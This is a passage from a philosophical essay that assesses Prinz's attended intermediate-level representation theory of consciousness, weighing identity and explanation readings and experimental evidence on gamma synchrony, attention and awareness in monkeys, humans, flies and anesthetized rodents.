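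A more basic difficulty is that all animal brains evolved, and evolution could build them only from living cells. In 1950 every wristwatch had a balance wheel, but it would have been wrong to conclude that nothing else could keep time on a wrist. Similarity among actual cases is weak evidence about what is possible, especially when the cases share a history.

Prinz's point about begging the question is stronger, but it applies to both sides. If functionalists cannot assume that a silicon system with the right functions would be conscious, Prinz cannot assume that it would not be. The result fits Zangwill's title, since multiple realizability remains unproved. It is therefore not a decisive objection to the theory, but Prinz has not shown that it is false, as he must if his identity claim is to exclude machines.

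### Identity or explanation

Mole distinguishes two ways to read the full statement, and illustrates them with digestion. We can say what digestion is by calling it the process that makes the nutrients in food fit for the body to absorb. We can also explain how the body does it by saying that digestion happens when and only when enzymes from the pancreas act on food that the stomach has broken down. Similarly, Prinz is saying what consciousness is on the identity reading, and how brains produce or realize it on the explanation reading.

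Several passages support an identity reading. The full statement is the conclusion of the chapter "What Is Consciousness?", and the quality-space argument is explicitly about where to make identity claims. Prinz writes of "neural essences" on page 290, and on page 286 he makes hedged remarks about the conscious properties of a given gamma vectorwave in every possible world where it occurs.

On page 279, however, Prinz describes the link between attended intermediate-level representations and gamma vectorwaves as "neither metaphysically nor nomologically necessary." Something is metaphysically necessary if it could not have been otherwise under any circumstances, and nomologically necessary if the laws of nature guarantee it. Most philosophers now think true identities are metaphysically necessary. If water is H₂O, there could not be water without H₂O, even in a universe with a very different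 history.

Prinz says that the link is nevertheless "counterfactual supporting", meaning that we can infer from it what would happen if things were somewhat different. Mole illustrates this with a piece of furniture held together by duct tape. The tape explains why the furniture stands, because it would collapse without it. But tape is not essential to furniture, since a carpenter could have used screws. We can test an explanation by asking what would happen in situations close to the actual one, but to test an identity we have to consider every possible situation, however remote.

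Mole concludes that Prinz is offering an explanation. He notes that Prinz's rejection of multiple realizability and talk of neural essences are therefore stronger than Prinz's explanation requires. The theory therefore also does not fully answer the metaphysical question of what consciousness is. Prinz acknowledges a gap between physical descriptions and phenomenal experience.

The sentence on page 279 may not settle the matter, however, because it is about attended intermediate-level representations and does not mention consciousness. Prinz could consistently hold that another creature might attend to such representations without gamma vectorwaves but would have no experience, because it would have only the psychological half of the essence and not the neural half. This interpretation fits the passages about joint essences better than Mole's does.

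However, the claim that perceptions are conscious when and only when they are attended would then hold only for creatures with gamma vectorwaves. Prinz would also need a reason to think that the other creature has no experience, rather than having experience by other means. Neither the quality-space argument nor the case against multiple realizability provides one. Prinz may well have intended an identity, but his arguments support at most an explanation.

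### What follows for a system without gamma

The identity reading applies to every possible system. Let G stand for gamma vectorwaves that make intermediate-level representations available to working memory:

Necessarily, for any system x, x is conscious if and only if x has G.

An artificial network without gamma lacks G, so it is not conscious. Better attention, a larger memory or the ability to describe its own states would not make it conscious, because none of these would supply G, which is part of the essence of consciousness.

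The explanation reading has to be limited to a certain range of systems. Insects digest food without a pancreas, so the statement about pancreatic enzymes is false of them, but it is still a good explanation of human digestion. Prinz describes his own aim as explaining how consciousness arises in the human brain, which suggests a similar limit:

For any system x with a brain like a human's, x is conscious if and only if x has G.

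An artificial network does not have such a brain, so the theory does not settle whether it is conscious or imply that it could be. Concluding that it could be conscious would require the further assumption that any process doing the same job as gamma synchrony would also produce consciousness.

| System | Identity reading | Explanation reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person who loses gamma synchrony, with nothing to replace it | Not conscious | Not conscious |
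| A person in whom another process does the same job | Not conscious | No verdict |
| An artificial network without gamma | Not conscious | No verdict |

Blocking gamma in human brains could not decide between the readings, because both predict that experience would stop, as the first row shows. Their predictions differ only when something else does what gamma does.

One can also keep an identity claim without excluding machines. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that identities can be limited to a domain. Pain might be one physical state in humans and another in mollusks, much as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of temperature, which in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. A vacuum can also have a temperature, though it contains no molecules.

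Prinz could similarly say that consciousness in humans is a gamma vectorwave with a certain psychological role, and leave open what it might be in other systems, including the machines he discussed in a 2003 paper on artificial experience. He would then need to explain why both cases count as consciousness. The gas and the vacuum both count as having a temperature because temperature plays the same part in the laws of thermodynamics in each. The obvious parallel is that consciousness plays the same psychological role in humans and in other systems, but Prinz denies that the role is enough on its own.

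## Does attention go with gamma synchrony in experiments?

If attention works through gamma synchrony, neurons that respond to an attended object should be more synchronized than neurons that respond to an ignored one. Recordings from monkeys mostly show this difference in the middle stages of vision. Prinz's theory also requires that attention never occur without gamma synchrony. The evidence for that is much weaker, because people can attend to pictures that produce almost no gamma rhythm.

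### Synchrony within one visual area

In the best-known experiment, published in 2001, Fries and colleagues recorded from V4, an area in the middle stages of the visual system, in two macaque monkeys. Each monkey kept its eyes on a central spot while two striped patches appeared. One patch was inside the recorded neurons' receptive field, the part of the visual field they respond to, and the other was outside it. A cue showed the monkey which patch to attend to. The monkey earned a reward by releasing a bar when the white stripes of that patch turned faintly yellow, and it had to ignore the same change in the other patch.

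The patches were the same whichever one the monkey attended to, so differences in neural activity reflected attention. Fries and colleagues measured spike-field coherence, a value from 0 to 1 for how consistently spikes occur at the same phase of the local field potential. The table gives the median changes when the monkey attended to the patch in the receptive field.

| Period | Gamma synchrony | Synchrony below 17 hertz | Firing rate |
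|---|---|---|---|
| The second before the patches appeared | +10% | −51% | +5% (not significant) |
| 50 to 150 milliseconds after they appeared | +16% | −8% | −0.5% (not significant) |
| From 300 milliseconds onward | +19% | −23% | +16% |

Gamma synchrony was higher with attention just after the patches appeared, but firing rates did not begin to differ until about 450 milliseconds later. The extra synchrony was therefore not just a result of more spikes.

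But the neurons also had a gamma rhythm when the monkey ignored their patch, and attention increased its coherence with the spikes by about a fifth, which would raise a coherence of 0.10 to about 0.12. Prinz treats attention as a condition that a perception either meets or fails, so he would have to explain why 0.12 is enough and 0.10 is not. The effect also varied. From 300 milliseconds onward, coherence rose in 167 pairs of recording sites and fell in 40.

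In *Gamma-band synchronization in visual cortex predicts speed of change detection*, Womelsdorf, Fries and colleagues (2006) used the same recordings to test whether synchrony was related to performance. They compared the fastest quarter of trials (average response time 346 milliseconds) with the slowest quarter (490 milliseconds). Gamma coherence was already higher on fast trials than on slow ones about 350 milliseconds before the stripes changed color. Just after the change, gamma power was 14.1 percent higher on fast trials and firing rates were 8 percent higher.

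When the recorded neurons represented the ignored patch, strong gamma went with slow reactions. If alertness had caused both stronger gamma and faster reactions, gamma should have been stronger on fast trials wherever the monkey was attending. This is good evidence that the effect depends on which stimulus the neurons represent, but it comes from the same two monkeys as the 2001 result, so it does not independently confirm that result. The review *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* (2013) raises the possibility that V4 inherited the effect from an earlier visual area.

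### Synchrony between areas

Synchrony within V4 could strengthen a signal, but on Prinz's account the signal must also become available to working memory, which involves other parts of the brain. In *High-Frequency, Long-Range Coupling Between Prefrontal and Visual Cortex During Attention* (2009), Gregoriou, Gotts and colleagues recorded simultaneously from V4 and the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region that helps direct the eyes and attention. When monkeys attended to a stimulus in the receptive fields of both sites, the two areas became more strongly coupled, especially at gamma frequencies.

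The two areas' activity was offset by about 8 to 13 milliseconds. Gregoriou and colleagues suggest that the offset gives signals time to travel between the areas and take effect, so that spikes from one area arrive when the other is excitable. At 50 hertz, a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so an offset of 10 milliseconds is half a cycle, and the two areas would take turns firing. This is still synchrony in the broad sense, because the lag is stable, but it doesn't fit a description of attention as neurons firing at the same moment.

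The coupling also appeared to start in the frontal eye field, which makes sense if the area helps direct attention to a stimulus. But this does not show that perceptual information then travels from V4 to working memory, the part of the process that matters most to Prinz.

*Attentional stimulus selection through selective synchronization between monkey visual areas* (Bosman, Schoffelen and colleagues, 2012) tested a setup much like the earlier apple and pear example. Two stimuli activated separate sites in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but each stimulus activated the same V4 site equally strongly. The V4 site synchronized mainly with the V1 site for the stimulus that mattered to the task. At gamma frequencies, influence ran mostly from V1 to V4.

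This result fits Prinz's theory better than the rise in coherence within V4 does, because synchrony differed between two senders with the same receiver. The by-product account of coherence tries to explain this kind of result without assuming that coherence benefits communication.

Gamma also does not always accompany signals traveling forward through the visual system. *Directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1 and V4* (2021) reports strong gamma influence from V1 to V4, as Bosman and colleagues found. But within V1, gamma influence ran mainly from the deep layers to the middle and upper ones, which is a feedback direction. Gamma at a site therefore does not show that the site is sending information toward working memory.

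### Rhythms at different frequencies

Bosman and colleagues found that the V1 site for the relevant stimulus had a gamma peak 2 to 3 hertz higher than the other V1 site and 4 to 6 hertz higher than V4. This appears to be a problem for synchrony, because rhythms at different frequencies drift relative to each other.

Supratim Ray and John Maunsell raised a related objection in 2010. They showed that the peak frequency of gamma in the visual cortex rises with the contrast of the stimulus, as Hermes, Miller and colleagues recount in *Stimulus Dependence of Gamma Oscillations in Human Visual Cortex* (2015). Contrast varies across an ordinary scene, and even across one object, so neurons that respond to the brightly lit side of an apple might have a rhythm of 50 hertz while those that respond to its shaded side have one of 44. Some researchers concluded that such rhythms could not bind features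 together or control communication.

Lowet, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1*, replied that synchrony does not require a shared, constant frequency. They recorded nearby groups of V1 neurons whose gamma frequencies differed because their visual input differed. When the frequencies were close enough, the groups repeatedly pulled each other's rhythms closer and pushed them apart, so some phase relations were more common than others.

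A simple model of two coupled rhythms shows how this could work. Let φ be how far the faster rhythm leads, in degrees. Let d be the difference between the rhythms' natural frequencies and k the strength of the coupling, both in hertz:

dφ/dt = 360 × (d − k sin φ)

If k is 4 and the natural frequencies differ by 2 hertz, φ settles at 30 degrees, where the expression in brackets equals zero. The coupling has brought the two rhythms to the same frequency, and the phase-locking value (PLV) is 1.

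If the natural frequencies differ by 6 hertz, the coupling is too weak to stop the faster rhythm from gaining on the slower one. It gains only 2 cycles per second when φ is 90 degrees, but 10 when φ is 270 degrees. The rhythms therefore spend much more time near 90 degrees than near 270, though they regularly pass through every phase difference. This partial synchrony gives a PLV of about 0.38.

This is a good reply for neurons that are close together or strongly connected. But when the connections are weak and the frequencies differ a lot, the model produces almost no synchrony, so Ray and Maunsell's objection still applies.

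The difference matters for two of Prinz's claims. To make a perception available to working memory, the neurons carrying it need a suitable timing relation only with the neurons that receive it. But Prinz also uses a shared gamma rhythm to explain the unity of experience, such as seeing a yellow cab and the street behind it together. That explanation requires coordination between neurons that respond to distant parts of a scene with different contrasts, where differences in frequency are the biggest problem.

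### When attention reduces gamma

Attention can even weaken gamma in V1. Chalk, Herrero and colleagues (2010), in *Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1*, recorded from V1 while macaques did a demanding detection task. Both gamma power and spike-field coherence fell when the monkeys attended to the stimulus in the neurons' receptive field.

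Chalk and colleagues suggest that attention weakens gamma by reducing the inhibition that helps produce it. A stimulus that extends beyond a neuron's receptive field causes neighboring cells to inhibit that neuron, and in their experiments gamma was strongest with stimuli that engaged this inhibition. Reducing the inhibition would let the neuron respond more to the stimulus inside its receptive field. Attention could then improve perception by changing inhibition, and the change in synchrony would be a side effect.

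The result conflicts with a simple rule that more attention means more gamma. Defenders of communication through coherence can reply that the strength of the rhythm within V1 matters less than its timing relative to V4. Bosman and colleagues found greater synchrony between V1 and V4 for the relevant stimulus, and a rhythm can be weaker in one area yet better synchronized with another.

The evidence is also more consistent in V4 than in V1. According to *Spatial attention modulates visual gamma oscillations across the human ventral stream* (2018), studies of monkeys regularly find more gamma synchrony for attended stimuli in V4, whereas the V1 results are unclear and the reduction there was small. This pattern fits Prinz's theory, which places conscious contents at the intermediate level. V1 handles much of low-level vision, so the theory does not predict that attention will strengthen gamma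 there.

Still, if reduced inhibition explains why gamma decreases with attention in V1, some other change in inhibition might explain why it increases in V4. Gamma would then change with attention in both areas without being the means of selection in either.

### Pictures that produce little gamma

A different problem is that some stimuli hardly produce gamma at all. Hermes, Miller and colleagues recorded from two patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. They separated two signals that earlier human studies had sometimes combined. One is the gamma rhythm, which appears as a peak at a particular frequency, often near 50 hertz. The other is broadband activity, a rise in power across frequencies from about 50 to 200 hertz with no such peak, which reflects neural activity without a common rhythm.

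The patients saw striped patterns and patches of visual noise, each for half a second. Stripes produced a significant gamma rhythm at 33 of the 34 electrodes over V1, V2 and V3. Noise produced one at only 2, though it produced broadband activity at 28. The patients could see both kinds of pattern clearly.

We can learn little about attention from these results alone, because the patients were supposed to look at a colored dot in the center of the screen. One of them pressed a button when the dot changed color. But one patient also had to identify each of 99 pictures as a face or a house, which required attention to the pictures. The patient answered correctly every time, in about 0.7 seconds.

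Two electrodes recorded from the part of V1 and V2 that represents the center of gaze. Faces produced no significant gamma rhythm at either electrode, and houses produced a significant rhythm at only one. A few sites representing the edges of the pictures had weak gamma. The fusiform and parahippocampal gyri, which are important for perceiving faces and houses, had broadband responses but no gamma rhythm. The brain evidently passed on enough information for recognition and a decision without a detectable gamma rhythm in the regions that seem most relevant.

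Fries and his colleague Nicolas Brunet dispute how common this is. Their group had found abundant gamma in V1 and V4 while macaques looked freely at natural images. Hermes (2015) replied that for some stimuli any oscillation is no larger than the noise in the recording. Hermes also rejected a proposed 130-hertz oscillation, attributing it to the brief response when a picture first appears and to the recording equipment.

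In *Human visual cortical gamma reflects natural image structure*, Brunet and Fries (2019) then reanalyzed the human recordings and found that the strength of gamma varied systematically with the structure of the natural images. This shows that natural images can produce gamma in people, but not that every image a person can attend to produces it.

Other work links gamma closely to what is in the picture. *Functionally Distinct Gamma Range Activity Revealed by Stimulus Tuning* (Bartoli, Bosking and colleagues, 2019) found that gamma in the human visual cortex responds especially to striped patterns and to red and orange. *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations* (Hermes, Petridou and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that predicts from an image how much gamma it will produce.

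A red apple would therefore tend to produce more gamma than a green pear, even when someone is looking for the pear. People can still attend to green things, so the strength of gamma cannot by itself determine what they attend to. Prinz could reply that attention depends on how much gamma a stimulus produces compared with what it would produce if ignored, but that would not explain how people attend to a picture that produces no gamma at all.

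A better defense is that the rhythm may be there but too small to detect. Each electrode in the Hermes study was 2.3 millimeters wide and combined the activity of a great many neurons, which could hide a rhythm in a small group of cells. The data do not rule this out, but this defense makes the theory harder to test, and anyone who relies on it would need to show the rhythm in recordings from smaller groups of cells. Until then, the face and house results are the strongest evidence here against the claim that attention always involves gamma synchrony.

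### Changing the timing of signals

Most of these experiments measure synchrony and attention without changing the rhythm or the timing of spikes, which researchers would have to do to show that timing matters. Even the evidence that gamma influence runs from V1 to V4 is statistical. It shows that activity in V1 helps predict later activity in V4, which could also happen if a third area drives both with different delays.

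In 2025, Drebitz and colleagues used pulses of current in V2 to send extra spikes to V4. Their experiment is a strong test of this kind because it also measured behavior. The pulses raised the median proportion of missed targets from 6.7 to 11.0 percent in one monkey and from 4.3 to 6.9 percent in the other. When the spikes reached V4 near the peak of its excitability, they also delayed correct responses by about 45 milliseconds in one monkey and 70 in the other. Spikes that arrived at the least effective phase caused no significant delay.

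The delay seems to have come from the pulses' effect on V4. Among pulses that arrived at an effective phase, those followed by an above-average number of V4 spikes delayed the response by about 56 milliseconds, while those that produced no extra spikes caused no significant delay. The pulses impaired performance about as much whether the stimulated V2 neurons represented the ignored shape or the target. This suggests that timing can let a signal affect V4 even when it comes from neurons representing an irrelevant shape.

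The analysis has some weaknesses. For the tests involving phase, Drebitz and colleagues used only the 42 of 57 sessions in which stimulation increased misses. This exaggerates how much the pulses harmed performance, but there is no obvious reason it would make the harm depend on phase. They also defined the most and least effective phases from the high and low points of the data, which would produce some difference even in random data. They checked for this and found that a difference as large as the one in misses would arise by chance about twice in a thousand.

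The experiment varied the timing of an extra signal rather than the rhythm itself, and the researchers found that the pulses did not substantially affect how the V4 rhythm progressed. The light-stimulation experiment by Lewis and colleagues also controlled the input to the visual cortex, but it measured the spikes the cortex sent out rather than what the animals did.

*Enhanced Behavioral Performance through Interareal Gamma and Beta Synchronization* (2023) describes human studies that tried to impose a rhythm directly by applying a weak alternating current through the scalp. Current at 20 hertz, in the beta band, slowed people's movements, and current at 70 hertz sped them up. These results are evidence that rhythms can affect behavior, but they concern the speed of movement, not which stimulus a person selects.

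A more direct test of Prinz's theory would shift the spikes carrying an attended stimulus by a few milliseconds without changing their number. If attention works through gamma synchrony, the stimulus should lose its advantage when its spikes arrive at a bad phase of the gamma cycle, and an ignored stimulus should gain one when its spikes arrive at a good phase. The 2025 experiment makes this outcome more plausible, but its pulses added spikes, and they disrupted perception rather than switching attention from one shape to the other.

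### Attention in fruit flies

In fruit flies, the rhythm linked to attention is slower than gamma. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan recorded local field potentials in the brains of fruit flies watching visual objects. Activity at 20 to 30 hertz increased when an object became more salient, for example because it was new or the researchers had paired it with an odor. The increase also correlated with the flies' attempts to track the object.

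Martyna Grabowska and colleagues extended this work in 2020 by recording from the central complex, a part of the fly brain involved in navigation and choice. When flies attended to an object, oscillations at 20 to 30 hertz were stronger and locked onto the timing of the object's features. This is a correlation, like most of the monkey results, but it resembles them closely enough that it would be odd to accept them as evidence about attention and dismiss the fly result because of its frequency.

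The 30-hertz boundary between beta and gamma is a convention. If the inhibition in the earlier example of a 40-hertz rhythm lasted 37 milliseconds instead of 22, the same circuit would run at 25 hertz, and researchers would call its rhythm beta. Volleys of spikes could still arrive when the receiving cells were excitable or when they were inhibited, so the explanation of how timing selects a signal doesn't require a rhythm faster than 30 hertz.

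Within a particular brain, the frequency can still matter a great deal. Drebitz and colleagues found that phase affected reaction times similarly from 40 to 80 hertz, and that the effect disappeared toward the beta range. From this we know which rhythm controls the sensitivity of V4 in monkeys, but not which rhythm would do the same job in a fly.

Beta is sometimes linked to successful attention in monkeys too. The 2023 study found that beta synchronization in frontal and central areas predicted fast reactions, although Womelsdorf and colleagues had found less beta power in V4 on fast trials. Gamma also differs between mammals. According to *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* (2024), dark stimuli increase gamma in the visual cortex of macaques, while mainly bright stimuli increase it in mice. Macaque cortex can generate the rhythm on its own, whereas in mice the retina and other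 structures outside the cortex are involved.

Prinz could deny that flies have attention in his sense without evidence that it makes their perceptions available to a working memory. That demand is reasonable, but frequency plays no role in it. If flies met it, he would have to either say that they still lack consciousness because their rhythm is too slow or remove gamma from the general statement of his theory. The experiments give him no reason to draw the line at 30 hertz. He could still use gamma to explain how attention works in monkeys and humans, but a theory that also covered flies would have to specify the timing relation between signals and leave the frequency open.

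## Does conscious experience go with gamma synchrony?

The attention experiments measured how the brain selects a stimulus, but few checked whether the ignored stimulus also went unseen. To learn whether gamma synchrony goes with experience, researchers compare the brain's response to a stimulus that a person consciously perceives with its response to the same or a very similar stimulus that the person does not. In some of these comparisons, synchrony between distant parts of the brain appeared only for stimuli that people saw, which favors Prinz's theory. But gamma activity within a single area often looks the same whether or not there is any experience.

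The results bear on different claims about gamma synchrony, and a finding can count against one without counting against the others. One claim is that gamma synchrony is sufficient for consciousness, so that experience occurs wherever it does, and another is that it is necessary, so that there is no experience without it. A more modest claim is that gamma at the intermediate level of perception marks awareness, so that a researcher could use it to tell which stimuli a person saw. Prinz is committed to the claim that gamma is necessary, at least in human brains, and to something close to the claim that it marks awareness. He does not hold that gamma is sufficient, since it must also make perceptions available to working memory.

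### Rivalry between the eyes

When each eye receives a different picture, people usually see one picture for a while and then the other, rather than a blend. This effect, called binocular rivalry, is useful because experience changes while the pictures stay the same. *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception* (Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues, 1997) studied a form of it in cats that had a squint from early in life. Such cats perceive the signals from their two eyes alternately. When the eyes received conflicting stimuli, V1 neurons that responded to the stimulus the cat continued to perceive became more synchronized.

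Looking back on this work, Brunet and Fries add that gamma fell for the suppressed stimulus, while firing rates hardly changed for either stimulus. This is good evidence for synchrony in particular, because a general increase in activity cannot explain the difference.

However, the effect was in V1, and Prinz does not think V1 contributes directly to experience. Kemmerer lists V2, V3, V3A, V4, V5, V6 and V7 as his likely candidates for the intermediate level. Prinz could reply that synchrony in V1 helps determine which eye's signals reach those areas. Gamma in V1 would then help select what becomes conscious without being part of the conscious state. The cats may also have attended to whichever stimulus they perceived, so the experiment cannot separate attention from consciousness. Prinz would expect them to do so, because he thinks attention and consciousness always go together.

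*Rhythms of Consciousness*, a study of rivalry in people, proposes that the contents of experience depend on which groups of neurons join a large gamma-synchronous ensemble. These ensembles would form and dissolve at a theta rate, around 4 to 7 times a second. At 5 hertz, each would last 200 milliseconds, or eight cycles of a 40-hertz rhythm. This would explain why people often miss the second of two targets when it follows the first by 180 to 500 milliseconds.

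### Words that people do and do not see

Words shown briefly allow a closer comparison, because people can say whether they saw them. For *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (2007), Melloni, Molina and colleagues showed 15 people a word for 33 milliseconds, with a geometric pattern before and after it. Changing the brightness of the patterns made the word either visible or invisible. A second word followed about half a second later, and participants judged whether the two words were the same. They were right 94.5 percent of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2 percent of the time, about chance, when it was invisible.

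The invisible words still had an effect. In a separate test, 20 people sorted words as natural or man-made, and they were 15 milliseconds faster when a word immediately followed a hidden word from the same category. Their brains had evidently processed the hidden word extensively, perhaps including its meaning.

Scalp recordings showed gamma of similar strength for visible and invisible words, but its timing between regions differed. From 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, the average phase-locking value across all pairs of electrodes was higher for visible words, at frequencies of 50 to 57 hertz. The phase-locked pairs linked the back of the head with parietal and frontal sites, often across hemispheres.

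Melloni and colleagues found varied lags between electrodes, and more synchrony between distant electrodes than near ones. The synchrony is therefore unlikely to have come from a single source in the brain whose signal spread through the skull to many electrodes, because that signal would have reached them with no lag and the synchrony would have weakened with distance.

Local gamma was equal even though awareness differed, which is evidence against treating local gamma as sufficient for consciousness, or even as a marker of it. The long-range result fits Prinz's theory better, because perceptual information presumably has to travel some distance to become available to working memory. But that result is not very secure, because the sample was small and a difference this large would turn up about one time in 23 even if visibility made no difference to synchrony.

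The synchrony was also brief, reaching significance for about 50 milliseconds, less than three cycles at those frequencies. If people went on experiencing the word after that, gamma synchrony may start an experience without being necessary for it to continue. Prinz could reply that a word on the screen for 33 milliseconds might produce an equally short experience. Melloni and colleagues leave open whether the synchrony is itself the correlate of experience or triggers later processes that are.

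Other studies also find that synchrony differs between seen and unseen stimuli, but they don't always agree on the frequency. *To Perceive or Not Perceive* (Castelhano, Rebola and colleagues, 2013) found more activity at 30 to 75 hertz, and more phase synchrony at high frequencies, when people perceived an object. *Neuronal integration in visual cortex* (2012) reports that visible and invisible faces produced similar patterns of activity, but only visible faces produced changes in synchronization.

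*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* reports recordings made inside patients' skulls while they viewed masked and unmasked words. Unmasked words increased synchrony in the beta band 300 to 500 milliseconds after they appeared, with no detectable increase in the high-gamma band. Masked words did not change synchrony in either band.

This is evidence against the view that conscious experience requires gamma synchrony. Prinz's best reply is that doctors place such electrodes where a patient's treatment requires, so the electrodes may miss the neurons with the relevant rhythm. Otherwise he would have to accept that beta synchrony can serve the same function, as he might for fruit flies.

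### Seeing more without more gamma

Comparing seen with unseen stimuli has its own weakness, because a clear picture is easier to see than a noisy one and also gives the visual cortex a stronger signal. If gamma is higher when people see the picture, the increase may reflect the stronger signal rather than the experience. Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012), in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex*, separated these effects by making pictures easier to see in two ways.

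Six epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex viewed photographs of people, partly hidden by visual noise, for 150 milliseconds each, and said whether they had seen a person. Some photographs had less noise than others, and the patients had studied clear versions of half of the photographs a few minutes before. Less noise and earlier study each made patients more likely to report a person, by similar amounts. The same was true of 24 healthy volunteers.

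Seven electrodes responded more to pictures with a person than to backgrounds alone. At five of them, gamma was higher when patients reported seeing someone, which on its own would suggest that gamma is a marker of awareness. But gamma also rose at six electrodes when the pictures were clearer. Studying the pictures beforehand did not raise gamma at any electrode, even though patients saw more after studying them. Aru and colleagues calculated that they had about a 90 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent change, so any change they missed was probably fairly small.

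The finding weakens the claim that gamma marks awareness, and Kemmerer uses it against Prinz. But the electrodes may not have been at the intermediate level that Prinz's theory concerns. They lay over the lateral occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus, which Aru and colleagues call higher-order visual areas and which are not on Prinz's list of candidates. Kemmerer, however, treats a face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus as an intermediate stage in face perception. Until the boundary between the levels is clearer, it is hard to say which recordings could count against the theory.

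A better reply for Prinz is that his theory is about neurons that fire in step, and the electrodes may not have measured that. The strongest effects were at 70 to 150 hertz, as part of a broad rise in power that began near 50 hertz. Like the broadband activity that Hermes and colleagues recorded, this rise may reflect more firing without a common rhythm. Aru and colleagues had too few electrodes to test synchrony between areas, which they say remains a viable candidate.

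Prinz could give the same reply to two other results. Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, used MEG to record from 25 people looking at barely detectable faces. Gamma amplitude did not differ significantly between trials in which they perceived a face and trials in which they did not. In *Intracranial spectral amplitude dynamics of perceptual suppression*, broadband gamma in part of the visual cortex increased when a drop in contrast made the stimulus invisible. Gamma power seems to be a poor guide to what people see, so Prinz can no longer cite studies of it in his favor.

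### Noticing a shape without using it

People who report a stimulus have usually also held it in memory and decided what to do about it, so gamma might reflect these later processes. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, tried to separate them from seeing. Participants watched a grid of short lines, which occasionally formed a square, inside a ring of red disks. At first they only had to spot a dimmed disk, and half of them never noticed the squares. Questions about shapes then alerted everyone to the squares, and they did the disk task again. In the last part, they ignored the disks and looked for diamonds among the lines.

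| Task | People who noticed the squares | Extra gamma for squares |
|---|---|---|
| Spot dim disks | 16 of 32 | No |
| Spot dim disks, after questions about shapes | 32 of 32 | No |
| Spot diamonds | 32 of 32 | Yes |

Gamma at 30 to 40 hertz increased only when the shapes mattered to the task. In the second part everyone was aware of the squares, yet the squares produced no measurable increase, which weakens the claim that gamma is necessary for awareness. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* also describes a negative voltage over the back of the head, about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the shape appeared, that was present whenever people noticed the squares. The experiment was therefore sensitive enough to detect some effect of awareness.

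Prinz might say that participants paid little attention to the squares in the second part, so the gamma was too weak to measure. This would fit the finding that attention raises gamma modestly. But then he would have to accept that very little gamma is enough for awareness. The questionnaire came at the end of each part, so it could not show that people saw every one of the 240 squares, but this helps him only a little.

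A stronger reply is that Pitts and colleagues measured gamma relative to the moments before each change, when the participants were already looking at a grid of lines. The result shows that noticing a square added no detectable gamma to an experience already under way, but not that the whole experience occurred without gamma. They also measured amplitude, about 400 milliseconds after the shape appeared. Melloni and colleagues found a difference in synchrony at around 100 milliseconds, when amplitude did not differ, so both results could be correct.

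There is some disagreement about how far the finding extends. *The role of brain-localized gamma and alpha oscillations in inattentional deafness* did find gamma-band activity in a study of people who failed to notice sounds, and suggests that earlier tasks were too simple to engage attention in the same way. If so, gamma may depend on how hard people are working as well as what they perceive.

### Gamma in areas that handle concepts

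Kemmerer raises a different difficulty, though he agrees with Prinz that the look of a bicycle enters experience while the high-level concept used to recognize it does not. As evidence, Kemmerer points to people with damage to the anterior (front) temporal lobes, who may fail to recognize a famous person but still consciously see the face.

Yet gamma also increases in many high-level areas when people see recognizable things. If gamma were sufficient for consciousness, the concept of a bicycle should be conscious along with the look of one. Prinz can answer that he never claimed gamma was sufficient, since his theory requires it to occur at the intermediate level. That answer is consistent, but it means gamma explains less. Both representations have gamma and only one is conscious, so the difference must come from something else.

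That something could be working memory. Prinz might argue that working memory takes in images and inner speech but not concepts themselves, so gamma in high-level areas makes nothing available to it. He would need evidence for this, and his explanation would then depend mainly on availability.

He could also question whether the high-level areas have the right kind of gamma, since they may become more active without becoming synchronized. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, one of the two studies Kemmerer cites, found no increase in high-gamma phase synchrony for visible words. This is the best answer to Kemmerer's objection, but the same finding also casts doubt on a link between conscious perception and high-gamma synchrony.

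### Anesthesia and seizures

Gamma can also occur when an animal is probably not conscious. Aru and colleagues point out that Gray and Singer's 1989 recordings, which started this line of research, showed strong gamma in the visual cortex under anesthesia. This is evidence that local gamma is not sufficient for experience.

Synchrony sometimes persists under anesthesia too. Aggarwal, Brennan and colleagues (2019), in *Coherence of Visual-Evoked Gamma Oscillations Is Disrupted by Propofol*, gave mice equally strong doses of two anesthetics and recorded their brains' responses to visual stimuli. Propofol disrupted the coherence of the evoked gamma, as Prinz might predict, but isoflurane preserved it. If the mice had no visual experience under either drug, coherent gamma is not sufficient for consciousness. Prinz can reply that isoflurane may have kept the signals from reaching working memory.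 His theory allows for that, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of it.

The opposite case is more awkward for him because it bears on whether gamma is necessary. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* describes rats under sevoflurane, an anesthetic that lowered the gamma coherence between areas of their cortex. Researchers then delivered the drug carbachol to the prefrontal cortex while continuing the anesthetic. The rats woke and tried to stand, and 4 of the 11 regained full mobility, but their gamma coherence stayed as low as it had been before the carbachol.

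Prinz's best reply is that being awake differs from perceiving something in particular. His theory concerns the cells that carry a given perception, and measuring coherence between large areas of cortex might miss synchrony among those cells. This reply is reasonable in the case of a rat that only struggles to right itself. It is harder to believe that the four fully mobile rats perceived nothing, so for them Prinz has to suppose that the relevant synchrony was present but the electrodes did not detect it.

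Epileptic seizures show that synchrony alone is not sufficient for consciousness. In an absence seizure, neurons across much of the cortex fire together about three times a second, and the person loses awareness for several seconds. This rhythm is far slower than gamma, so it is not a counterexample to Prinz's theory. Prinz can also argue that neurons firing together on such a scale cannot form the distinct vectors his theory requires.

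### A test of two other theories

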